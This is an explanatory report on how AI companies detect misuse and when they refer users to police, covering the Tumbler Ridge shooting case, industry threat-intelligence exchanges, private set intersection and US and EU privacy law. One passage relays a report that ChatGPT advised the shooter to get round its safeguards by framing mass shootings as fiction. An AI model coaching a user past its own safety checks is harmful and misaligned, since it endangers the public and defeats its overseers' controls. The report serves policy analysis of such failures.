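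OpenAI's most detailed explanation is a letter to Canada's AI minister from its vice president of global policy, Ann O'Leary. According to O'Leary (2026), an automated system detected the account in June 2025. Human reviewers then considered whether it had broken OpenAI's rules and whether to refer it to the police. OpenAI banned the account but decided against a referral because it had not identified "credible and imminent planning". The user had described scenarios involving gun violence, according to Wall Street Journal reporting relayed in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Moves to Dismiss Tumbler Ridge Lawsuits* (2026).

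An OpenAI spokesperson also explained the company's caution by saying that overly broad referrals could cause distress and other unintended harm, according to ARY News' *OpenAI banned Canada shooting suspect months before attack*. The Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP) confirmed that OpenAI contacted it after the attack, according to the Vancouver Sun's *RCMP confirm police were contacted about Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT* (2026).

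It is less clear who made the decision. British Columbia is suing OpenAI and alleges that safety staff recommended calling the police but chief executive Sam Altman and other leaders overruled them, according to Bot Mutiny's *British Columbia Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman Over Tumbler Ridge School Shooting* (2026). Plaintiffs in other lawsuits blame the global affairs team. OpenAI denies those claims, according to Bond's *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (2026). If the allegations are true, a different written threshold might not have changed the outcome, because the people who knew the case best already wanted to report it.

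After the ban, she opened a second ChatGPT account, which OpenAI's system for detecting returning users missed. OpenAI found it only after her name became public.

Bot Mutiny reports that, in court, OpenAI says ChatGPT refused over 1,800 of her prompts and urged her more than 500 times to seek professional help. These figures help to defend the model's behaviour, but they also raise questions about the company's monitoring, because 1,800 refusals is a lot for one person, though some may have concerned minor matters. OpenAI adds that she complained about ChatGPT's updates in autumn 2025 and said she would switch to another AI model. Her use of ChatGPT then fell by more than 90 percent. If she did switch, another company may hold the most recent evidence of what she was planning.

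### What OpenAI and Canada changed

According to O'Leary's letter, OpenAI had already begun to loosen its referral criteria "several months ago" with help from experts in mental health, behaviour and policing. The new criteria allow for cases in which someone may be about to commit violence but has not discussed the target, means and timing with ChatGPT. Under these criteria, OpenAI would have reported the account it banned in June.

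It is unclear why nobody looked at the account again. Some of the changes seem to have come before the attack, but the letter doesn't mention any review of accounts banned under the old criteria. Re-examining violence-related bans each time the criteria loosen would be an obvious precaution.

OpenAI also promised to set up direct contacts with Canadian police, improve its detection of banned users who return, and periodically reassess the thresholds of its automated systems. Altman later apologised to the town for not alerting the police.

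British Columbia's privacy commissioner opened an investigation into OpenAI in June and ordered the company to produce documents in September. OpenAI has challenged that order in court (The Canadian Press, *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order*, 2026). The province's attorney general has asked Canada's federal government to change the Criminal Code to make AI companies accountable (The Canadian Press, *B.C. attorney general seeks Criminal Code change*, 2026). This request did not itself create a duty to report.

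OpenAI argues that it had no such duty, and told the American court hearing the lawsuits that it doesn't have a psychotherapist's special duty to warn when a patient threatens an identifiable person. It made a similar argument about a 2025 shooting at Florida State University, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. The distinction has some force, since a therapist knows the patient and can ask questions before deciding. But OpenAI's reviewers had read enough to ban this user for misuse connected with violence.

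### Where to set the threshold

The best argument for a lower referral threshold is that police may have the rest of the evidence. A provider can read a violent fantasy but can't see whether the user owns a gun or whether neighbours have complained. If the provider needed proof of a target, a weapon and a date before making a referral, it would have to complete an investigation without the necessary records.

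The police time needed to find each attacker depends on how many other people write similar things. Suppose a provider's reviewers see 50,000 accounts with violent content in a year, and ten of the users will go on to attack someone. Under a strict rule, the provider refers 200 accounts, including those of three attackers. Under a looser rule, it refers 2,000, including those of six. Referring all 50,000 would include all ten. The looser rule adds 600 referrals for each additional attacker, and going from there to referring everyone adds 12,000 for each. If each referral takes the police five hours, they would need about six full-time officers under the looser rule and about 140 if the provider referred everyone.

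These numbers are invented, and the real ones could change the answer. The new criteria would have caught Van Rootselaar, but that does not show how many harmless people they would also catch. O'Leary promised to work on transparency about referrals but gave no count of them. OpenAI could publish how many accounts it refers and how many of those the police considered worth pursuing.

A referral can do harm even when the police quickly dismiss it. An officer at the door may frighten a novelist or endanger someone in a mental health crisis. People who expect a chatbot to report them may stop confiding in it, including some whom it might have persuaded to get help. Others may switch to a model that runs on their own computer. ChatGPT also has users in countries where the police treat political dissent as a threat, so a rule written for Canada could be dangerous elsewhere.

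Fictional framing makes these judgements harder. Mother Jones reported that ChatGPT advised Van Rootselaar to get round its safeguards by presenting mass shootings as fictional or hypothetical (relayed in The Canadian Press, *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations*, 2026). A provider can't treat a fictional framing as proof of innocence, but far more people write crime fiction than commit murder.

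The legal limits on disclosing conversations are also unsettled. OpenAI tried to keep Van Rootselaar's chats sealed, partly by citing the Stored Communications Act, a US law that restricts disclosure of electronic communications. On 3 December, Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley found that OpenAI had not shown that the law applies to ChatGPT, and ordered the release of court filings that describe the chats, with narrow redactions. Her ruling concerned court records, not reports to the police, but if other courts agree, chatbot users may have less legal protection than they expect.

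Amazon's reports show how a legal duty to report could go wrong. If companies face punishment for every threat they miss but not for false reports, they have a reason to report everything to the police. A duty limited to cases where a trained reviewer finds a serious risk would be safer, provided companies must also record their reasons for not reporting.

The Tumbler Ridge case supports dropping the requirement for a complete plan, but it doesn't support reporting every violent conversation. When OpenAI bans someone over possible violence, specialists could decide whether to refer the case to the police without approval from the company's policy or communications staff. If they decide against it, the company could keep the conversations for a fixed period and reopen the case if the person returns. This would keep some innocent people's most disturbing conversations for longer, but it would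 expose far fewer of them to the police than reporting every violent conversation would.

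## Exchanging threat intelligence between company security teams

Security teams also warn each other without going through the police or a clearing house. They exchange *threat intelligence*, which is information about who the attackers are, how they work, and which accounts, addresses and tools they use.

Suppose the Ostrey Capital fraudster has also used the model to build a fake bank login page that steals passwords. If the provider's security team finds the page, it has four main ways to tell others.

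| Channel | Who takes part | What they share | Speed | What recipients may do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private tip | Teams that know each other | Almost anything the sender may lawfully disclose, including unconfirmed suspicions | Minutes to days | Whatever the sender allows, usually searching their own records |
| Public threat report | Everyone, including the attacker | A description and selected indicators | Weeks to months | Anything lawful |
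| Industry forum | Companies that have signed an agreement | Subjects the agreement covers | Varies | Uses the agreement permits |
| Government-run feed | Companies and agencies that sign up | Mostly technical indicators | Seconds in principle, sometimes weeks | Protect their systems, and pass indicators on if the sender's markings allow it |

Tips from OpenAI led Meta to the Burke Institute and led Anthropic to one of the Kenyan accounts. But a tip depends on knowing someone at the other company. Forty companies would need 780 relationships (40 × 39 ÷ 2) for each to have a contact at every other. With a forum or feed, each company needs only one connection.

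A public report can reach companies that nobody thought to contact, as when Anthropic's report helped OpenAI recognise "A2Z". Such reports usually come too late to block a login page that is online for two days, but they may still help another company find the person who built it.

### Indicators that software can read

Cybersecurity teams have spent more than a decade automating this kind of exchange. The US Department of Homeland Security began developing two standards for it in 2012 and later handed them to an industry standards body. STIX is a format for describing threats, and TAXII is a method for sending those descriptions between computers.

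A STIX entry for the fake login page might contain:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| What to look for | The page's exact web address |
| Kind of activity | Theft of passwords |
| Valid | 3 March to 2 April |
| Confidence | 85 out of 100 |
| Handling | TLP:AMBER |

The provider puts the entry on a TAXII server. The social network's software checks the server every few minutes, finds the entry and blocks posts that link to the page. The entry has an expiry date because an honest business may later buy the same address.

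The handling field uses the Traffic Light Protocol, a set of labels for how far recipients may pass information on. RED information stays with the people who received it. Recipients may pass AMBER information to colleagues and clients who need it, or only to colleagues if the label is AMBER+STRICT. GREEN information can circulate within the recipient's professional community but not in public, and CLEAR information can go anywhere. The labels depend on trust and cover only who may see the information, so the social network can't tell from an AMBER label whether it may ban someone because of that information.

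The US government has adapted this system for AI companies. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) is the part of the Department of Homeland Security that helps protect important computer networks. Its *AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook* (2025) invites companies to send in details of attacks, including the attacker's prompt and the model's response. CISA then checks the information, removes the source's identity, adds context and shares it as the labels allow.

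The playbook's checklist covers whether the sender got the information directly or from another organisation, and how confident the sender is in it. These details help a company notice when what looks like independent evidence is its own tip coming back.

However, the playbook excludes "AI safety topics", including risks to life, health and property. The login page could qualify as a cybersecurity problem, but the false investment advertisement probably could not.

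### What the 2015 Act protects

A company that shares information about an attacker may worry about lawsuits or about breaking competition law by cooperating with a rival. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 protects companies from liability, including under antitrust law, when they share cyber threat indicators with the government or each other in the way the Act requires. It also exempts indicators sent to the government from freedom of information requests and prevents regulators from using them for enforcement.

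In return, a company must remove personal information that isn't directly related to the threat. It could share the email address the fraudster used to send his login page, but it would have to leave out the retired teacher's phone number.

The protection covers only threats to information systems and defenses against them. A page that steals passwords is such a threat because it tricks people into helping the fraudster get past a security control. But nobody breaks into a system when Martin Hale persuades the teacher to transfer her own money. Most of Ostrey Capital's activity therefore seems to fall outside the Act, as would an influence operation that only publishes posts. The definition of a threat also excludes speech protected by the First Amendment.

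In early December 2026 the Act is in force, but its protections run only until 11 December. Its original term ended on 30 September 2025, and Congress has since revived it through temporary funding bills, most recently the one covered in *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law* (DiMolfetta, 2026). *Major cyber info-sharing law would get a brief reprieve* (Matishak, 2026) reports that the House introduced another stopgap bill on 8 December that would extend the Act, and that the law has already lapsed a handful of times in two years.

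A longer renewal has support from both parties. Banks, utilities and other industries want Congress to extend the protections through 2035 (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization*). The main obstacle is Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the committee responsible for the Act. According to Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026), he wants to add a ban on officials pressuring social media companies to restrict speech. The committee's senior Democrat has accused him of confusing the law, known as CISA 2015, with the agency CISA. Paul will soon lose the chair because Democrats take control of the Senate next year.

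The uncertainty seems to have done limited damage so far. Michael Daniel, who leads the Cyber Threat Alliance, a group of companies that share threat intelligence, told Roll Call that he had not seen "too much change" in sharing. But he thought the Act's status might have discouraged organisations from starting to share or from sharing more. His members already had agreements and were used to cooperating, so he can probably judge the effect on them better than the effect on newcomers to this kind of sharing, who include many AI companies.

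Daniel also wants Congress to update the definitions for AI. He thinks they arguably already cover much of what AI companies need to share, but he would add distillation attacks, in which someone copies a model by training another on its answers.

### The government's indicator feed

The 2015 Act also required DHS to set up a system for receiving indicators. CISA runs this system, Automated Indicator Sharing (AIS), which is free to join. The figures below come from the DHS Office of Inspector General's *CISA Has Not Finalized Plans for Automated Cyber Threat Information Sharing* (2025), the latest of several official audits.

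| Year | Participants | Indicators and defensive measures shared |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 188 | 1,732,389 |
| 2018 | 252 | 4,407,831 |
| 2019 | 268 | 4,584,463 |
| 2020 | 304 | 12,041,366 |
| 2021 | 150 | 9,888,099 |
| 2022 | 135 | 809,844 |
| 2023 | 88 | 1,052,596 |
| 2024 | 105 | 10,281,582 |

CISA's Automated Indicator Sharing (AIS) system lost 65 percent of its participants between 2020 and 2024. The volume of information shared through it fell by 93 percent between 2020 and 2022, largely because one federal agency stopped contributing. The agency had unspecified security concerns about moving information into AIS, according to The Record's *CISA pledges to resolve issues with threat sharing system after watchdog report*. In May 2022, CISA also paused its efforts to promote AIS without explaining why, and at least one major organisation did not know the system existed.

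The recovery in 2024 also depended on a single company, a cybersecurity platform that joined in March and supplied 89 percent of the feed for all participants and 83 percent of the feed for federal agencies. Without it, the year's total would have been about 1.5 million indicators, and that figure probably counts many of them twice because the same indicator can appear in both feeds.

The DHS Office of Inspector General's *DHS Made Limited Progress to Improve Information Sharing under the Cybersecurity Act* (2020) found that only 2 of 188 AIS participants contributed anything in 2017, and 9 of 252 in 2018. Each participant benefits from what others send but has to do the work of preparing its own indicators, so most have a reason to wait for others to contribute. CISA also had no full-time staff for AIS at the time, and the program's manager spent only 20 percent of her working hours on it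 in 2018.

Many of the indicators were also hard to use. Of 17 participants auditors asked, 11 said they lacked the context to decide what to do. An internet address with no explanation might belong to an attacker, a hacked school or a hosting company with thousands of honest customers. Two years later, the DHS Office of Inspector General's *Additional Progress Needed to Improve Information Sharing under the Cybersecurity Act* (2022) found that most indicators still lacked enough context. Auditors also could not verify the reported growth in volume. CISA has since added a score to each indicator so that participants can filter out the less reliable ones.

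Automated sharing was not always fast. One Treasury team received information from CISA weeks or months after the attackers had been active, according to the Intelligence Community Office of the Inspector General's *Interagency Joint Report on Compliance with the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act* (2025). Senior prosecutors generally could not recall a case where information shared under the Act was used as evidence.

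Other official findings are more positive. The same joint report concludes that sharing improved in 2023 and 2024 and was generally timely, and it identifies no harm to privacy. *Implementation of the 2015 Information Sharing Act* (2025), by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, also finds that the Act has helped. Both reviews cover much more than AIS, including emails, briefings and written warnings. The Act may well have made companies more willing to talk while AIS itself performed poorly.

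AIS's reach may also have declined less than its number of participants, because some organisations receive its indicators through commercial products. The private companies interviewed for the 2025 audit found AIS useful. However, only 10 of the 135 participants contacted gave any feedback, and satisfied users may have been more willing to reply.

AIS costs about $1 million a month to run, or roughly $114,000 a year for each of its 105 participants. CISA told auditors it had no near-term plans to close the system and would finish evaluating its costs and benefits by June 2026.

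### The Frontier Model Forum's agreement

AI companies have set up a much narrower exchange of their own. In March 2025, all members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for developers of the most capable AI models, signed a voluntary agreement to share safety information. The Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) lists the signatories as Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI.

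The agreement covers three categories of information. Little about Ostrey Capital would fit any of them.

| Category | The Forum's examples | What might qualify in the Ostrey Capital case |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerabilities and exploitable flaws | Jailbreaks (ways past a model's safeguards), harmful data planted in training material | A jailbreak the fraudster used |
| Threats of unauthorised access to models or manipulation of them | Possible attackers, methods of attack, technical indicators | His details, if he broke into another customer's account |
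| Capabilities of concern | Help with biological or chemical weapons, advanced cyberattacks, models acting autonomously | Nothing |

The agreement also limits what recipients may do with the information, which the Traffic Light Protocol does not. It permits nine uses:

- detecting threats
- developing models safely
- preparing for incidents
- evaluating models
- strengthening safeguards
- safety research
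- writing safety guidance
- monitoring for misuse
- finding weaknesses in a company's own systems

Meta could test its filters against a jailbreak that OpenAI found, but it could not use the jailbreak in a sales pitch against ChatGPT.

Several members of the Frontier Model Forum belong to companies that also own large platforms. Meta has Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, Google has YouTube, Microsoft has LinkedIn, and Amazon has Twitch. In theory, the group could connect many prompts with the accounts that published the results. But the Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* describes the agreement's purpose as managing key risks to national security and public safety, such as biological weapons and advanced cyberattacks. Its examples don't include everyday fraud and influence operations.

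The Forum argues that a narrow scope brings together the specialists who work on a particular danger and gives them information they can use. A vague mandate could flood them with irrelevant warnings, such as a list of fake investment firms sent to a team that studies biological weapons, while the people who most need a warning never receive it. Members may also stop taking part if sharing exposes them to lawsuits, regulators or competitors. AIS supports part of this argument, since its millions of indicators were of limited use to people who could not tell which ones mattered.

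The agreement leaves out the misuse these companies report most often in public, such as fraud. These are also the cases where a provider's records and a platform's records complement each other best, whereas a biological threat may leave no public post for a platform to find. The Forum says its agreement deals with risks that are hard to address through channels for more general AI. That is a good reason to leave fraud out only if the same companies share fraud cases through another channel.

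The Forum has already done a little work beyond severe risks. Before the agreement, it helped notify researchers at other member companies about OpenAI's threat reports, many of which concern scams and propaganda. A separate agreement for fraud and influence operations, with its own specialists and rules, could use the same legal and technical groundwork without distracting the people who work on weapons risks.

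The results of sharing through the Frontier Model Forum are hard to judge. In February 2026, the Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities* reported that members had shared security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and safety protocols. In May, the Forum added that this had led to "concrete safety and security improvements". It gave no count of items shared, accounts found or flaws fixed, and no example that an outsider could check. Some secrecy is justified, because publishing a working jailbreak would help attackers, but a yearly count of flaws fixed would reveal very little.

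The Forum also planned to try sharing with companies outside its membership, starting with other frontier AI developers. A social network that doesn't build such models would presumably have to wait longer.

### Exchanges against scams

Exchanges designed for fraud are a closer fit for the Ostrey Capital case. In 2024, Google, the Global Anti-Scam Alliance and the DNS Research Federation launched the Global Signal Exchange to pool indicators of scams, such as web addresses. Model providers, platforms and hosting companies can all search for these indicators.

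In March 2026, Google, Amazon, Meta, OpenAI and other companies signed the Industry Accord Against Online Scams and Fraud at the Global Fraud Summit. According to the Digital Watch newsletter (2026), they promised to use AI to detect scams, share more information with each other and with law enforcement, respond faster, and teach people to recognise fraud.

OpenAI's signature matters because it puts a major model provider alongside companies that host the advertisements and messages. But the promises, as summarised, include no deadline, minimum contribution or target, so a company could keep them by sharing only ten web addresses a year.

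Some smaller partnerships against scams have reported specific results. Singapore's police alerted Meta to the tactic behind the dormant "shell pages", and email addresses from the National Elder Fraud Coordination Center exposed a network of more than 2,000 accounts.

The accord's members could likewise publish which indicators they received, what they found and what they did about it. As with Lantern, a count of the indicators shared would mean little by itself, because recipients may already have blocked many of the scam addresses and other addresses may have gone offline.

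## Matching records without pooling user data

A company can share a scam's web address without exposing anyone's private details. Phone numbers and email addresses are more sensitive, because any long list of suspects will include some innocent people. Sharing hashes of phone numbers instead of the numbers themselves hides almost nothing. To compare lists this way, the model provider hashes the phone numbers on its list, the platform hashes its users' numbers in the same way, and the two companies look for hashes that appear on both lists.

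### Why hashing is not enough

Nobody can run a good hash function backwards, but an attacker can hash every possible phone number and see which one gives the right code. There are ten billion possible ten-digit numbers. At a billion hashes a second, trying them all takes ten seconds:

10,000,000,000 ÷ 1,000,000,000 = 10

A billion hashes a second is a modest assumption. Figures in *MAC Address Anonymization for Crowd Counting* (2020) imply that a single gaming graphics card of that period could compute about 5.7 billion hashes a second, enough to try every number in under two seconds.

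Hashed names are no safer. *Options for encoding names for data linking* (2018) describes a demonstration at the Australian Bureau of Statistics in which researchers hashed every name in a directory and identified a volunteer's name from its hash in a few seconds. An attacker can't hash every possible email address, but can try the many that appear in leaked databases.

A recipient that already has the email addresses can match the hashes without guessing. In 2024, staff at the FTC, the American consumer protection agency, cited its case against BetterHelp, an online counselling service that sent Facebook hashed email addresses. The agency alleged that Facebook learned who was seeking counselling and used this to target advertisements.

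Companies can add a shared secret to each phone number before hashing it. A thief who steals the list but not the secret then can't test guesses. But every participating company has to know the secret, so each can still reverse the others' lists.

*Practical Hash-based Anonymity for MAC Addresses* (2020) describes another method, which some services use to check whether a password has leaked. The user's software sends only the first part of the password's hash, and the service returns every hash that begins the same way, so it can't tell which one the user wanted. With phone numbers, however, the returned hashes would be easy to reverse, so each query would expose a batch of other people's numbers.

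### Private set intersection, step by step

*Private set intersection* is a cryptographic method that lets two companies find the entries their lists share without revealing the rest to each other. In one version, based on Diffie–Hellman key exchange, each company disguises the entries on both lists with its own secret number. The order doesn't affect the result, so an entry that appears on both lists ends up with the same disguised value.

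The companies agree on a large prime number p and a function H that turns any identifier into a number between 1 and p − 1. The provider picks a secret number a, and the platform picks a secret number b. Neither secret may share a factor greater than 1 with p − 1, because two different identifiers could then end up with the same disguised value. The notation "mod p" means the remainder after dividing by p.

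1. For each identifier x on its list, the provider computes H(x)^a mod p and sends the result to the platform.
2. The platform raises each of these numbers to the power b and returns the results, H(x)^(ab) mod p, in the same order.
3. For each identifier y on its own list, the platform computes H(y)^b mod p. It shuffles these results and sends them to the provider.
4. The provider raises them to the power a, which gives H(y)^(ab) mod p, and looks for numbers that also appeared in step 2.

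If both companies hold the same identifier, the numbers match because

(H(x)^a)^b = H(x)^(ab) = (H(x)^b)^a

Suppose the provider suspects three email addresses and the platform suspects four. Only the Ostrey Capital fraudster's address is on both lists, and H maps it to 38. With p = 101, a = 3 and b = 7, the provider computes 38³ = 54,872, which leaves a remainder of 29 when divided by 101. The platform sees the remainder but not the 38.

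| | Provider's three addresses | Platform's four addresses |
|---|---|---|
| After H (kept private) | 11, **38**, 70 | **38**, 15, 52, 83 |
| After the company's own secret (sent to the other) | 18, 29, 4 | 42, 99, 81, 53 |
| After both secrets (compared) | 48, **55**, 22 | **55**, 93, 80, 3 |

The number 55 appears in both columns of the last row. It is second among the provider's results, so the provider knows that its second address is also on the platform's list. The provider also learns that the platform's list has four entries. It can't turn 93, 80 or 3 into addresses, because it would need the platform's secret to test a guess.

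The platform learns that the provider's list has three entries, but not whether any of them matched unless the provider tells it. The companies therefore need to agree in advance whether both will get the result. If the length of a list is sensitive, a company can pad it with random entries that match nothing.

With a prime as small as 101, anyone could find the secrets by trying them all. Real systems use primes of more than 600 digits, or elliptic curves, which give similar protection with much shorter numbers. They should also use new secrets for each comparison. If the platform reused its secret, the provider could compare the platform's disguised lists from two weeks and see how many entries had been added or removed, though not whose they were.

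### Showing only a count, or only strong matches

Sometimes the companies only need to know whether their lists overlap enough to justify an investigation. In that case, the platform can shuffle the provider's numbers in step 2 before returning them. The provider still sees a 55 in both sets but can't tell which of its three addresses produced it.

A count can still reveal whether a particular person is on the platform's list. The provider could submit one real address with 999 invented ones, and a count of one would show that the real address matched. It could also submit 1,000 real addresses, then remove one and submit the rest again. If the count fell from 40 to 39, the removed address was a match. Adding a small random number to each count makes this harder, but someone who can repeat the query many times can average out the randomness.

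Another variant reveals an account only if the number of matching identifiers reaches a threshold. For example, the platform might require at least two matches among the email address, phone number and payment card before the provider learns about an account. The provider would then learn nothing about an account that matched only on a shared family phone number.

A platform can share a note about an account so that a provider can read it only if the provider holds at least two of three identifiers for that account. The platform locks the note with a secret key and splits the key into three pieces. Suppose the key is 7. The platform picks a random slope, say 3, and draws the line y = 7 + 3x, which crosses the vertical axis at 7. The pieces are three points on this line: (1, 10), (2, 13) and (3, 16). The platform locks each piece so that only a provider with the corresponding identifier can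 open it. A provider that opens two pieces can draw the line, read off the 7 and open the note. One piece isn't enough, because a line through a single point can cross the axis anywhere. To require three matches, the platform would use a curve that three points determine.

The platform can also use the note to explain why it suspects the account. Without a note, an investigator learns from a private match only that two companies hold the same address. Lantern's participants get more context because every Lantern signal has a label.

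The provider also can't test guesses by itself, as it could with hashes, because testing each guess requires the platform's secret. The platform can therefore limit how many entries it processes. At 10,000 entries a day, trying all ten billion phone numbers would take a million days, or about 2,700 years. This may be the most important advantage of private set intersection over hashing, but it depends on the platform enforcing a limit.

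### How fast it is

Private matching is now fast enough for lists much longer than most investigations need. *Multi-Party Private Set Intersection from Intersection-Gated Oblivious Pseudorandom Function* (2026) tested a protocol for several participants with 262,144 entries each. Matching took 0.80 to 1.38 seconds, depending on the number of participants. Each list had nearly 38 times as many entries as the total number of account signals Lantern's participants shared in 2025.

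Those times assume that participants are semi-honest, meaning that they follow the protocol but may try to learn what they can from the messages they receive. A version that also withstands participants who break the protocol took between 2.01 and 4.53 seconds. In a test with shorter lists, this version transferred about 14 megabytes with 3 participants and 43 megabytes with 15.

The Diffie–Hellman method is slower but simple enough to estimate by hand. With elliptic curves, each disguised entry takes up about 32 bytes. If both companies have 262,144 entries, the provider sends that many, and the platform sends back twice as many:

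3 × 262,144 × 32 bytes ≈ 25 megabytes

Each company has to disguise both its own entries and the other's, which takes 524,288 operations. A processor core that does 20,000 a second needs about 26 seconds, and a company can divide the work among many cores. Researchers have also tested multi-party methods on lists of about a million entries, as in *Communication Efficient Multiparty Private Set Intersection from Multi-Point Sequential OPRF* (2025).

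Ordinary private matching finds only exact matches, so it can't recognise an altered copy of Martin Hale's portrait from its perceptual hash. "Fuzzy" methods match entries that lie within a chosen distance of each other. *Fuzzy PSI from Symmetric Primitives with Exact Logarithmic Dependence on Distance Threshold* (2026) reports that the work required rises slowly as this distance grows. In one version, making the distance 16 times larger increased the data transferred by about half and the running time by about a third. But that test used points with only two coordinates, whereas a PDQ hash has 256 positions, so it is weak evidence that the same approach would be efficient for pictures.

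### What the cryptography cannot fix

The companies' choice of lists affects privacy more than the protocol's speed does. In the earlier example, the provider's test flagged 95 fraudsters and about 5,000 innocent people. Suppose the provider matches this list against all of the social network's users, and 60 percent of each group have accounts there. The matches will include 57 fraudsters and about 3,000 innocent people. The fraudsters' share hasn't changed, because they are no more likely than the innocent people to have accounts, and the provider has learned that about 3,000 innocent people use the network. Matching the list only against users the network already suspects would be far more useful.

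Restricting the lists to suspects doesn't stop a participant from adding other people to find out about them. An employee who is stalking a former partner could add her email address to a list of 10,000 suspects. If it matched, he would learn that she had an account and that the other company suspected her of something. A fraudster who had bribed an employee could use the same method to check whether the other company suspected him. The stronger protocols don't prevent this, because they make participants follow the steps correctly but don't verify that each entry belongs on the list.

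People have used public lookup features for years to find out who has an account. *Hey there! You are using WhatsApp* (2025) describes researchers enumerating three billion WhatsApp accounts, and cites several earlier cases. In 2010, researchers put 10.4 million email addresses from a data breach into the friend-finding tools of eight social networks. Two years later, another team tried ten million American phone numbers and found 21,095 WhatsApp accounts in two and a half hours. These cases show how much someone can learn when a company answers too many such queries, though they involved ordinary product features rather than private matching.

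A quota prevents bulk searches but does little about a probe that needs only one entry. To help catch such probes, a company could give an independent auditor a hash of its whole list before each comparison, which would stop it from changing the list afterwards. The auditor could pick 200 of the 10,000 entries at random and ask to see the evidence for each. If 20 entries were improper, the auditor would have about a 33 percent chance of finding at least one. A single improper entry would have only a 2 percent chance of being picked, so the company also needs to log which employee added each entry and why.

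Wrong entries cause a different problem, because they match just as well as correct ones. Suppose the fraudster registered with the model provider using a phone number stolen from a nurse. She has a legitimate account on the social network, so her number matches, and the network receives an apparent tip about her from a respected company. A malicious participant could also deliberately add a dissident or a business rival to the list, which is called poisoning the list.

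Privacy makes such mistakes harder to find. Participants may notice an odd entry in a database they can all read, but no other participant can read a company's list for private matching, so the company that added the entry has to do most of the checking. Lantern's rule that a person must review each signal before uploading it would be just as useful here, and so would an expiry date for every entry.

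Private matching also misses people who use different identifiers on each service, as careful criminals do. Differences in formatting can prevent a match too. "+1 212 555 0147" and "(212) 555-0147" are the same phone number but have unrelated hashes, so the companies must first agree on a standard format for phone numbers and addresses.

The fraudster can change the email address on his account more easily than he can change the details his victims need. The advertisement has to send people to the Ostrey Capital website, and the teacher needs an account number to pay into. The website may connect the advertisement to the prompt even if he never reuses an email address. Companies can usually share its address openly, without private matching, once they have checked that it belongs to the scam.

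### What American law lets a company disclose

The Stored Communications Act of 1986 distinguishes the contents of communications from other records about users' accounts. Under the text reproduced by FindLaw, the services it covers may not knowingly disclose those contents to anyone unless an exception applies. The exceptions include the user's consent, reports to NCMEC and disclosures needed to protect the provider's "rights or property". In an emergency involving danger of death or serious injury, the provider may also disclose contents to a government body.

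A service covered by the Act may disclose account records, such as a name, email address or IP address, to "any person other than a governmental entity". The police can normally get these records only through legal process, with the customer's consent or in an emergency. If the Act covers the fraudster's model provider, the provider can therefore give his email address to a social network more freely than to a detective, though other laws and its own privacy policy may still prevent it.

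It is unclear whether the Act covers chatbots. It was written for services that carry people's messages and services that store or process data for the public. Colorado Lawyer's *From Prompt to Production* (2026) argues that a chatbot may be both, since it transmits prompts and replies and keeps a history of them. When the article came out in mid-2026, no reported decision had squarely settled the question.

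Pfefferkorn (2026) makes a stronger case for coverage in *Applying Federal Digital Communications Privacy Law to Hosted AI Models*. For more than 20 years, courts have accepted that data passing between a person and a website is an electronic communication, even when no human is at the other end, and they have treated search queries as contents. She concludes that prompts and replies are contents too. Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, also lists AI prompts among the content that the Act protects.

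The strongest counterargument is that the Act may not cover companies that use their customers' data for their own purposes. It protects the contents held by a storage or processing service only if the provider has no right to read them in order to offer other services. In 2024, a California appeal court ruled that Meta and Snap fell outside the Act because they could access and use customers' information for their own business purposes. The digital rights group EFF and two other organisations asked the state's Supreme Court to overturn the ruling. The same reasoning might exclude a chatbot company that trains its models on users' conversations, in which case the Act would not stop it from giving those conversations to another company.

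According to The Canadian Press, the judge in the Tumbler Ridge lawsuits was not persuaded by OpenAI's argument that the Act covers ChatGPT, but OpenAI had the burden of justifying secrecy. Her ruling therefore doesn't settle whether the Act applies, and another company could bring better arguments in a different kind of case. OpenAI's position would also restrict its own investigators, because if the Act does protect ChatGPT conversations, OpenAI needs an exception whenever it sends a user's prompt to a platform.

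Even a web address could count as contents if the provider found it only in a prompt. OpenAI and Anthropic already quote banned users' prompts in public reports, so they presumably think an exception or their terms of use allows it. The exception for protecting a provider's rights or property fits a jailbreak, which attacks the provider's own product, better than it fits a scam on someone else's service. The 2015 cybersecurity Act offers separate protection, but it probably doesn't cover most of Ostrey Capital's activity. Until courts decide, it is safer to share account records or already public material, and to leave prompts out unless a lawyer has identified an exception.

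### Data protection and competition law

Under the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a company needs a legal basis to share account records or messages. When the purpose is to prevent fraud, the most likely basis is a "legitimate interest" that the person's rights don't outweigh. Under the regulation's preamble, fraud prevention can be such an interest if the processing is strictly necessary. The company must also limit the data to what it needs for that purpose. The GDPR has stricter rules for data about criminal offences, so a shared list of "fraudsters" may need specific authorisation in national law.

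Private matching makes it easier to meet the GDPR's requirement to limit data, but the GDPR still applies to at least part of the exchange. The National Law Review describes an EU ruling in a case where an assessor received comments from shareholders and creditors with codes in place of names. The ruling held that whether such data is personal depends partly on whether the recipient can identify the people. On appeal in September 2025, the EU's Court of Justice kept that general approach but held that the sender must still inform people about who will receive their data.

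On this approach, hashed phone numbers remain personal data because the recipient can reverse them in seconds. The disguised entries in a private comparison are more likely to count as anonymous for a recipient that lacks the secret, but this doesn't extend to the matches, because the exchange is meant to identify them. Both companies therefore still need a legal basis for matching, however good their cryptography is.

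Firms that build online safety tools say that data protection law and contracts stop them from combining data across platforms, and that platforms are unwilling to share, according to the *Data landscape review report 2024 to 2025* (2026) from DSIT, Britain's science and technology department. The review drew on more than 55 reports but only 13 interviews and 9 survey responses, and these firms have a commercial interest in getting more data. Still, the findings suggest that better cryptography would remove only some of the obstacles.

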